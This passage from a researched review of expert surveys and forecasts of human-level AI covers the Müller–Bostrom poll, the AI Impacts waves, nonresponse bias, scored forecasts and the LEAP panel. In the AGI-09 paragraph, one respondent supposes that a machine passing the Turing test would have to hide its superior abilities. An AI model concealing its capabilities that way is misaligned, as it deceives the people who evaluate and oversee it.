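Müller and Bostrom tried to check for this bias by choosing 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the Thessaloniki conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressing them by personal email to answer. Three answered. The two from the most-cited group gave a date for a 50% chance of HLMI that was 25 years earlier than their group's median, and the Thessaloniki participant gave one decades later than the median for that group. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected HLMI later, but they admitted that the sample was too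 small to be confident. The three also answered only when pressed, and anyone who objected as strongly as Dreyfus is probably among the 25 who still didn't answer.

In 2017, Walsh gave the same definition to 200 authors from two general AI conferences, and the median year they gave a 50% chance was 2061. The Oxford respondents' median of 2040 was much closer to the 2039 he got from readers of a news website. This supports his suspicion about the Oxford sample. However, his respondents chose from a short list of dates and judged dozens of occupations first, which may have affected their answers.

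Müller and Bostrom wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts and did not claim that the poll produced well-founded predictions. The poll is fairly good evidence that many people in and around AI took HLMI by mid-century seriously. It is much weaker evidence about AI researchers as a whole, especially since nine in ten of the Greek association's members did not reply.

### The small polls before it

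Pollsters had asked similar questions since 1972, and several small polls preceded the Oxford one. The table draws on AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) and on the polls' own reports.

| Poll | Replies | What machines had to do | Main answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bainbridge, 2005 | 26 | Be functionally equivalent to the human brain | Median 2085 |
| AI@50 conference, 2006 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 41% more than 50 years, 41% never |
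| Klein, 2007 | 888 | Surpass human-level intelligence | Median between 2030 and 2050 |
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 50% year 2040 |
| Winter Intelligence conference, 2011 | 35 | Replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks | 50% year 2050 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–2012 | 37 | Roughly match humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 50% year 2035 |

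The AGI-09 poll used the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, report that respondents disagreed about whether this was harder than Nobel-quality research. One thought that it might be, because the machine would have to hide its superior abilities. They were also asked to imagine funding of $100 billion a year, which moved their dates by only a few years according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. (Because of a typing error, some of them read $1 billion.)

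*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a conference poll that set a stricter standard, including scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. It produced later dates, with a 90% chance of human-level AI by 2150. Respondents disagreed widely, and the middle half of their dates for a 50% chance ran from 2040 to 2080. Alexander Kruel's question covered a narrower set of skills, those of programmers and scientists. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* gives his respondents' median years as 2025, 2035 and 2070 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

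The polls of 2009 to 2012 agree fairly well, but they are not independent. Müller and Bostrom note a significant overlap between the people at AGI-09 and at the Winter Intelligence conference, and the largest group in their own poll came from a later AGI conference. Answers outside those circles could be very different. At AI@50, held fifty years after the Dartmouth conference that founded the field, four in five respondents chose "more than 50 years" or "never". That poll's stricter wording, "every other aspect of human intelligence", probably accounts for part of the difference.

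The economist Robin Hanson asked roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfields had moved towards human ability in the past 20 years. Most answered 10% or less. At 10% every 20 years, covering the whole distance would take 200 years. Hanson's sample was tiny and progress may not stay constant, but the experts had the advantage of judging work they had seen.

### From a distribution to a date

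Bostrom used the Oxford results in the first chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online guide to the book, he gave all three median years, explained why such polls may be inaccurate, and concluded only that the prospect deserved attention. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, which follows Bostrom's account, calls the milestone "human-level machine intelligence", the phrase that the questionnaire had avoided. The same page lists the most-cited authors' 50% year as 2040 instead of 2050, probably through a copying error, which makes them look as optimistic as the AGI group.

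In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom described the standard as doing "almost any job" as well as an adult human, which is more demanding than the poll's "most professions". He gave the median as "2040 or 2050", depending on the group, and added that "nobody really knows", according to the transcript in Amara's *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* The blog Wait But Why labelled the three median years "optimistic", "realistic" and "pessimistic". Respondents had not used those words, and "realistic" makes a 50% chance sound like a prediction.

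*What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas 2015), a Future of Life Institute post about the talk, presented the result as a prediction of superintelligence by 2040 or 2050. This wrongly leaves out both the probability and the gap between HLMI and superintelligence. By a rough calculation, a person who gave the overall median answer to every question would give superintelligence about a 16% chance by 2040 and a 29% chance by 2050. The calculation joins the median answers with straight lines and assumes that the gap doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives.

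*Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the Oxford poll collected probability distributions but analysed them only with descriptive statistics. The medians for 10%, 50% and 90% may come from three different people, so the 53 years between 2022 and 2075 may not match any individual's uncertainty. Reporting only 2040 leaves out that range and the disagreement between respondents, whose 50% years had a standard deviation of 153 years.

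The single date also made it harder to tell whether later polls disagreed with this one. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni asked Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when superintelligence would arrive. Walsh reports that 80 replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never". Etzioni presented these results as a rebuttal in an article titled "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". But the median Oxford respondent, who gave superintelligence only about a one-in-six chance by the early 2040s, would also have chosen "more than 25 years".

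## The AI Impacts surveys, 2016–2024

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions since 2016, so its surveys show how expert forecasts have changed over time. Researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2061 in the first wave and by 2042 in the fourth, from December 2024. The 2042 date is only two years later than the one in Müller and Bostrom's Oxford poll, which used a much less demanding standard. But when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks in the fourth wave, the date was 2098.

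### The four waves

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference; AAAI and IJCAI, two broader AI conferences; and the journal JMLR. It used the same six venues in 2024.

| Wave | Venues | Researchers contacted | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
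| 2016 | 2 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| June–August 2022 | 2 | about 4,270 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | 6 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 6 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

The team kept only 1,580 of the 2,052 replies to the last wave. According to Portfolio, the team removed the rest because it had invited those respondents by mistake. It published the results in September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* wrongly describes this wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time; the 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents.

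The questionnaire takes about 15 minutes. To fit in more questions, the team puts most of them to a random 5% to 50% of respondents. Different people therefore estimate the dates of HLMI and FAOL, but they are assigned to these questions at random. The team also tested the questions on volunteers, who explained how they understood each one as they answered.

### How the dates moved

The table shows the 50% years from each wave and their distance from the year of the survey.

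| Wave | HLMI | Years away | FAOL | Years away | Gap between HLMI and FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 | 122 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 | 142 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 | 56 years |

(The report on the 2023 wave gives the change in the HLMI date since 2022 as 13 years instead of 12, probably because of rounding.)

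Only two waves gave HLMI dates that fit the usual summary, that experts expect human-level AI in twenty to forty years. The 2016 date was more than forty years away, and the 2024 date was less than twenty. The FAOL dates have never been close to that range.

The predicted time until HLMI fell by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. Eight of those years are time that passed between the surveys, and the other 19 come from the predicted date moving earlier. If human-level AI had stayed the same number of years away, as people often joke it does, the date predicted in 2024 would have been 2069.

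The HLMI date moved by only two years between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve between 2022 and 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys, and many researchers presumably changed their minds as a result. But AI Impacts also expanded from two venues to six in 2023, so it was surveying a different population. AI Impacts points out that the larger sample gave similar answers about the risk of human extinction, but this is only indirect evidence about dates. The venues didn't change in 2024, so they can't explain that year's further five-year shift.

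Even with the same venues, the surveys can't show how much of the shift comes from people changing their minds and how much from new people joining the field. The best evidence on this is a late-2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, published in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*, which recontacted some of the 2016 respondents. This group's 50% year for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, but the result gives no sign that individual researchers were bringing their dates forward in those three years.

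Zhang and colleagues also surveyed new respondents, who gave human-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2060. The first AI Impacts survey, in 2016, gave 2061 for a harder standard. Zhang and colleagues required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, while AI Impacts' HLMI requires every task. AI Impacts warns in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) that the rewording makes the two surveys hard to compare. An easier standard should be met sooner, so either the new respondents expected slower progress than the 2016 group, or respondents don't pay much attention to the exact definition.

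### Tasks and occupations

FAOL should come no later than HLMI, since occupations consist of tasks, yet respondents put it decades later. The gap has narrowed from 105 years to 56 since 2022, but mainly because both dates have moved closer to the present. Respondents put FAOL 2.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2016, 3.8 times in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in 2024. Their early dates show a similar pattern. In 2023, they gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037, which were 4 and 14 years away (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). So people who think about occupations seem to stretch the whole forecast. If they were only allowing extra time for a few jobs that are hard to automate, the two early dates should have been closer together.

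AI Impacts assigns the questions at random, and hundreds of people answer each one, so the gap must come from the questions themselves. Grace and colleagues consider several explanations.

One possible explanation for the gap is that only the HLMI group had to assume undisrupted science, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or bans. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain most of the gap. In 2023, the HLMI group gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, which implies about 30% by 2037 if the probability rises steadily. The FAOL group gave 10% by 2037. If disruption were the only difference, the FAOL group would have to put the chance of something halting AI progress within 14 years at two in three, and hardly anyone believes it is that high.

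The difference could also come from the questions about particular jobs, which the FAOL group answered first. Respondents who had just thought of a very hard job probably still had it in mind when they estimated when all jobs would be automated, while those asked about "every task" may not have thought of any hard cases. If so, the later date might be the better estimate, because the respondents who gave it had thought more about the problem.

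Respondents may also have read the questions differently from how the team intended. Based on test interviews, Grace and colleagues suspect that some people include physical work when thinking about occupations but not when thinking about tasks. Others may have estimated when employers would actually replace all workers, although the question asks only when this would be feasible. A person could expect capable machines by 2042 and still think that hospitals, courts and schools would take another fifty years to adopt them.

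In 2023, the choice between the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities framings moved the HLMI date by 17 years, although this difference in wording shouldn't matter. The framing can't explain the gap between HLMI and FAOL, because the team uses both framings for both milestones. The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in their definitions, their assumptions about science and the questions that precede them. To separate the effects of these differences, the team could ask some people about HLMI after they have considered the particular jobs, and ask others about FAOL with the assumption of undisrupted science.

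Until someone does this, there is no good reason to treat the HLMI date as the experts' forecast and the FAOL date as an oddity. News reports usually treat them this way, which makes experts look more confident that human-level AI will arrive early than their answers as a whole suggest.

### When machines could replace AI researchers

The FAOL group considers four jobs, which are truck driver, retail salesperson, surgeon and AI researcher. The answers about AI researchers matter for any forecast that relies on AI speeding up its own development, because they come closest in the surveys to dating when that could begin in full.

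In the first wave, AI researchers expected their own job to be the last of the four to be automated. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) puts that date well after the year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance. The two forecasts are inconsistent under the survey's definitions, since a machine that can do every task can do an AI researcher's tasks.

In an announcement that DailyAI quotes, AI Impacts said that respondents in 2023 expected AI researchers to be automatable about 25 years earlier than respondents had in 2022. Over the same period, the HLMI date also moved earlier by about 12 years and the FAOL date by 48. A shift this large in fourteen months suggests that the earlier forecast had little basis. Respondents were also more likely to skip the question about AI researchers than any other. In 2023, one in ten of those who saw it left it blank, compared with an average of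 one in 25.

These forecasts fit reasonably well with the FAOL dates, which come from the same group of people, but badly with the HLMI dates. So this is probably the same inconsistency as before, and whatever makes people give late dates for occupations in general also makes them give late dates for their own.

The order of the four jobs is harder to dismiss, because the same people judged all four in the same way. They know far more about AI research than about surgery, so they may see real difficulties in research that outsiders miss, such as choosing which questions are worth studying. Or they may underrate the difficulty of surgery because they have never had to do it. In 2016, evidently only a minority of researchers shared Chan and colleagues' view that machines may take over AI research early. If the majority is right, most jobs would become automatable before an intelligence explosion,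 so the explosion would not be the cause.

### What respondents said about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts asks respondents how likely the feedback argument is to be "broadly correct": once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become "more than an order of magnitude faster" in less than five years. Respondents choose one of five ranges of probability. These were the answers in 2016:

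| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Half of the respondents thought the argument was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right. If each person's probability lies in the middle of the range they chose, the average is about 43%. In 2022 the answers were only slightly more favourable. AI Impacts reports that 54% chose "about even" or higher, and that the median answer was "about even".

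These shares are not probabilities that an intelligence explosion will happen, because the question is about what would follow if AI systems did nearly all research and development. A respondent who thinks the argument is correct may still think such systems are a century away. The question also doesn't separate people who doubt the feedback loop altogether from people who think a tenfold speed-up would take longer than five years.

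In a separate question, respondents assumed that HLMI exists and estimated the chance that the pace of global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result. The median answers in 2016 were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty years. The thirty-year median was again 80% in 2022, when respondents also gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of HLMI.

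The answers to the two questions are fairly consistent. A straight line between 20% at two years and 80% at thirty gives about 26% at five years, moderately below the 43% average for the feedback argument. The answers suggest that most researchers expect machines to speed up technology a great deal eventually, but disagree about whether it would happen within a few years.

They are much harder to reconcile with the FAOL dates. Suppose that HLMI arrives in 2061, the 2016 respondents' 50% year, and that technology is advancing ten times as fast by 2091. FAOL, with a 50% year of 2138, would still be 47 years away, and those years would bring as much progress as 470 years at the old pace. It is difficult to imagine which job would take that long to automate when machines could already do every task better than people in 2061. These views can't all be right, though no single respondent need have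 held them all, since different people answered the HLMI and FAOL questions.

When respondents to the first wave compared the two halves of their own careers, 65% said AI had progressed faster in the second half, 24% saw no difference and 11% said it had progressed faster in the first. Most respondents therefore already saw progress as accelerating when they gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 2061. Their answers are weak evidence of feedback loops, because the field was also rapidly gaining money, computing power and people at the time.

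### Who did not reply

The most common complaint about the surveys is that most of the people invited don't take part. One reader of Grace's online summary, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), argued in a comment that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks of AI, so they may never have opened the survey and would probably have answered differently from those who did.

In reply, AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%. Only about 15% of the people who look at the AI Impacts questions leave without answering any, and 95% of those who answer at least one reach the final page. In 2022 the team tried different logos on the invitation, including those of institutes known for their concern about AI risk, and the response rates were about the same.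 Respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as everyone else.

This defends the risk figures well, as intended, but is less help with the dates. The people who didn't answer a survey on "the future of AI progress" might be those who find the subject too speculative. They might well expect HLMI later than those who replied, and their attitude to risk wouldn't reveal this.

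The response rate is too low to rule out a large error. Suppose the 15% who replied in 2023 gave HLMI an average chance of 50% by 2047, and the other 85% would have averaged 30%. The average for everyone invited would then be 33%, and the year it reached 50% would be much later. If the other 85% would have averaged 70%, the overall average would be 67%, and it would reach 50% earlier. Nobody knows whether the nonrespondents differ this much, but they could shift the average even more in 2024, when only 10% replied.

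The evidence about dates suggests that a fuller response would have produced an earlier forecast, because people who studied in Asia were less likely to reply. In the first wave, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. AI Impacts could learn more by offering a random group of non-respondents much more than the usual $50 to take the survey, which Grace lists among the things the team could still do.

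### Too few people from the leading companies

Including more researchers from the leading AI companies would presumably make the forecast dates earlier, but probably not by much. If the added researchers made up 5% of the corrected sample, and each gave a 90% chance of HLMI by the year in which everyone else gave 50%, the average for that year would rise from 50% to 52%. In the 2023 forecast, the probability rose by about two percentage points a year between 2027 and 2047, so the 50% year would come about one year earlier.

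The main disagreement is over whether every researcher's opinion should count equally. Someone who thinks company staff know things that others don't would want to give their answers far more weight than their share of researchers, and correcting the sample would not resolve that disagreement. AI Impacts set out to measure the views of people who publish AI research, which is a reasonable aim but makes the surveys a poor guide to what the companies expect.

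### Fitting and combining the answers

In Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis, the choice of fitted curve hardly affected the forecast dates, but the method of combining people's curves did affect them. For full automation of labor (FAOL) in the 2023 survey, the averaged curve reached a 50% probability after 93 years, while the median individual answer was 70 years.

Adamczewski went further and combined the answers about tasks with the answers about occupations. His median expert gave a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that it would be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations. He also showed how widely the experts disagreed:

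| Year | Median probability | Middle half of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 20% | 1% to 60% |
| 2103 | 80% | 25% to 100% |

The published 50% year for HLMI in the same wave was 2047. Taken alone, that date suggests that experts gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by the late 2040s, but Adamczewski's figures, which come from the same questionnaires, suggest a chance of one in five.

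His approach has the advantage of using the FAOL answers. But combining the two questions makes sense only if they are about the same event, and nobody has yet explained why people answer them so differently. If the FAOL group was thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, its answers don't belong in a forecast of what is technically possible. AI Impacts welcomed the report in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and pointed readers to Adamczewski's public code, so anyone can apply a different method to the same data.

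### The age of the latest answers

The most recent answers date from December 2024, and AI Impacts published them 21 months later. If respondents still gave 2042 as the 50% year, they would now be placing HLMI 16 years away instead of 18. But they have changed their dates before. The 50% year moved five years earlier in the 14 months between the 2023 and 2024 waves, and at that rate it would have reached about 2034 by October 2026. This calculation shows how quickly such a forecast can go out of date, and is not an estimate of what researchers now think. Extrapolating in the same way from the first two waves, when the date moved two years in six, would not have predicted the jump in 2023.

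The October 2026 poll by Cybernews is more recent but can't replace a fifth wave. According to Playtech, 24.3% of its respondents expected AGI within two years and 19.4% within three to five. Together with those who thought AGI already existed, they made up two thirds of respondents. The poll's definition of AGI covers only intellectual tasks, which is a much easier standard than HLMI. Of all respondents, 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, so at least some of those who gave early dates were apparently counting on a discovery that nobody had yet made.

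## Forecasts checked against events

Most forecasts of human-level AI are for future years, so nobody can score them yet. But the dates of a few old forecasts have passed, and some surveys also asked about smaller achievements expected much sooner, such as winning a mathematics contest. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has been collecting AI forecasts to score them. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, though they were too optimistic about at least one task for robots.

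### The 1972 poll

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the earliest known poll on the subject. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated how many years it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

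No machine in 2022 had the general abilities of an adult, so the median date was too early. At least half of the respondents named a date that has now passed, and those who said 20 years were wrong by decades. The size of the median's error depends on when human-level AI arrives. If it arrives in 2032, the correct answer was 60 years, and the median of 50 was a good forecast for a technology that hardly existed. If it arrives in 2098, the date for full automation of labor in AI Impacts' latest survey, the correct answer was 126 years.

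The respondents were less optimistic than the usual story about early AI researchers suggests. Grace (2015) pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* that, more than 40 years later, events had not disproved almost three quarters of their answers. People who made public predictions in that period were more optimistic, while a poll also reaches people who would never have volunteered a date. All six predictions from before 1980 in AI Impacts' collection of public predictions put human-level AI less than 30 years away.

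Michie thought there was no objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, but some of his technical judgements have held up well. He argued that a trip to the tobacconist was much harder for a machine than a flight to the Moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked, and nobody could program a response to every possibility in advance. He also called generalising from examples the least understood part of intelligence, and much of the later progress in AI came from systems that learn from examples.

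The poll is weak evidence about forecasters in general. AI Impacts could not establish how the respondents were chosen or whether Michie ran the poll himself.

### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the old joke that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI compiled for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

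Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 predictions to a single year. He took the midpoint if a predictor gave a range, and the stated year if a predictor gave one with a 50% chance. Some statements fit this procedure badly. Someone who says AI will come "in about 100 years" may mean nearly the same thing as someone who says "within 100 years", but taking the midpoint of the second statement puts the two predictions 50 years apart.

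Psychologists have found that experts do well at repetitive tasks with quick feedback. People who predict human-level AI do so once or twice and may never learn the result, so Armstrong and Sotala expected the predictions to be poor. The data fitted this expectation. The predictions were often 50 years apart, so most must be wrong. About a third were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

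The failed predictions are weaker evidence than they seem that predictors habitually say "twenty years". By 2012, a prediction made in 1970 could have failed only if it forecast human-level AI in less than 42 years. Any collection of failed predictions would therefore contain mostly short ones, even if predictors had no such habit.

Armstrong and Sotala rejected a second popular theory, that predictors expect AI to arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts later found almost no correlation between a predictor's age and the time they expected AI to take (r = −0.017).

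The paper's best-known conclusion was that experts predict no differently from anyone else. It reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that this comparison rested on a misread spreadsheet. The public data had a column for how each prediction was made, with "expert authority" as one of eight possible entries, but no column for whether the person was an expert. The comparison therefore counted an AI researcher who gave a reasoned argument as a non-expert, and could count a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and I. J. Good appeared in both groups.

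Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the criticism and blamed a miscommunication about how he had coded the data. Armstrong then sorted the predictions again, this time by the predictor's field:

| Predictor's field | Predictions 10–25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI research | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI research | 27% | 23% |
| Futurism | 47% | 20% |
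| Other | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ considerably, which contradicts the claim that experts' and non-experts' predictions are indistinguishable. There is still some evidence of clustering. Armstrong thought every group except "other" still favoured dates 10 to 25 years ahead, but he called the data "incredibly sparse", and only about a quarter of the predictions from AI researchers outside AGI fell in that range.

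AI Impacts also found problems with the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing duplicates, survey results that the compilers had entered as single predictions, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years. After the team also added some missing predictions, the dataset had 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. Predictors before and after 2000 expected AI to take similar lengths of time, as the joke implies, but this is a weak test of the joke because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another.

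The AI Impacts team also compared the public predictions with polls of similar people and found that the polls gave dates roughly a decade later. We would expect this gap if people with surprising views are more eager to publish them. The gap also means that we can't judge how reliable the surveys are from the failed predictions in the MIRI database.

### Milestones from the AI Impacts surveys

The AI Impacts surveys cover dozens of narrower milestones as well as HLMI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the 2016 survey, noted that many of these were expected within a decade and would show how reliable individual experts were.

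The choice of milestones matters because a selective list can make the respondents look foolish. The list below includes the milestones for the 2020s highlighted in the summaries of the 2016 and 2023 papers, except whole occupations. It also includes four from the 2016 questionnaire that have a fairly clear standard. The list is too short for the proportion of correct forecasts to mean much.

| Milestone | Survey | 50% year | Result by October 2026 |
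|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2016 | about 2020 | Met in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-store employee | 2016 | about 2022 | Not met by the forecast date |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, using video of the screen | 2016 | about 2022 | Disputed |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2016 | 2024 | Probably met by 2023 |
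| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Probably met by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | about 2050 | Probably met in 2025 |
| Build a payment-processing website from scratch | 2023 | by 2028 | Probably met early |
| Download and fine-tune a large language model unaided | 2023 | by 2028 | Probably met early |
| Produce a song that passes for a popular musician's new work | 2023 | by 2028 | Disputed |

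The poker forecast was nearly exact. Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019. The Putnam forecast was about 25 years too late. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its mathematics model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. DeepSeek ran that test itself, outside the competition. The laundry forecast was too early, since no robot in 2022 could fold clothes at a shop worker's speed.

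Nobody officially decides when a milestone has been met, and the answer often depends on how strictly one reads the question. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of StarCraft II players in 2019, three years before the forecast date for the StarCraft milestone. However, it got its information directly from the game, while the question required a program to work from video. It also hadn't shown that it could beat the very best players half the time. On a strict reading, the milestone was still unmet in 2022, though a lenient judge would say that AlphaStar had the ability the question was meant to test.

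The essay question similarly required the text to pass plagiarism detectors. Language models easily passed software that looks for copied passages, but "plagiarism detectors" could now also mean software that looks for machine-written text. An imitation of Drake and The Weeknd fooled many listeners in April 2023, six months before the survey, but it doesn't clearly meet the terms of the song question because a person wrote and performed it and used AI only to change the voice.

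Checking forecasts before their dates arrive is also biased toward finding cases where progress beat the forecast. If a system meets a milestone in 2025 that was forecast for 2050, the error is clear immediately, but if the milestone is going to slip to 2070, nobody can show that until after 2050. The Putnam result is still a large error, but the list can't show that respondents were usually too pessimistic.

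### The 2022 forecasting tournament

A tournament avoids some of these disputes by fixing the questions and scoring rules in advance. In an early example, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters in 2021 to predict scores on AI benchmarks, standard sets of test problems. For MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected a best score of about 13% by mid-2022, and the actual score was about 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI researchers and superforecasters both underestimated progress on such tests. By the second year the researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

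The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament between June and October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular risks, and were rewarded for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. They answered 172 questions, and by mid-2025 the answers to 38 were known. Those 38 covered topics ranging from AI benchmarks to renewable energy and nuclear weapons, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

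Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. On AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened, and the superforecasters' were lower. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems had achieved by mid-2025:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
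| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The last row comes from posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

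The Brier score measures the error of such a forecast as (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84. The experts did better, but both groups did worse than an uninformed guess of 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

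A single unlikely event doesn't prove that a forecaster was wrong, since events with an 8.6% chance should happen about one time in twelve. Four surprises in the same direction are stronger evidence. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives odds of about 1 in 32,000, but that would be right only if the results were independent. They weren't, because all four depended on how fast language models improved. Anyone who underestimated that pace in 2022 would have been wrong on every row, so the table is better evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

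### The LEAP panel

In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which it asks the same people new questions every month. The panel started with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the questions cover both the near future and the next few decades, the institute can eventually check whether the most accurate short-term forecasters also have distinctive views about the long term.

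One of the first forecasts to go wrong was made in late 2025, when panellists predicted the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

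A reader's comment on that post makes the jump look smaller. The hard section had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% meant it had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but together they had solved three different problems. On this view, GPT-5.2 added two problems to what AI systems could already solve. The forecast was still far too low, since the experts didn't expect a single system to reach that score until 2030.

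In April and May 2026 the panel forecast AI time horizons, the length of software task a system can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. When the survey opened, the best system succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the public 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This already exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year, and a modest further improvement might exceed the other two.

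The experts also gave even odds that the 80% time horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. Their two answers imply a sharp slowdown. They expected the time horizon to grow by a factor of about 2.3 in eight months, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, and then to take three or four years to grow by a factor of about 2.4, from 3.4 to 8 hours. They may have had good reasons to expect progress to slow, but their forecast requires the slowdown to start almost immediately. The superforecasters' date for eight hours was 2028.

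The same survey asked about AGI, which the institute defined as a commercial system that outperforms a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also had to cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

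News reports could easily shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but that leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't happen this century. The table gives a rough correction by multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 80%:

| Year | Probability if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

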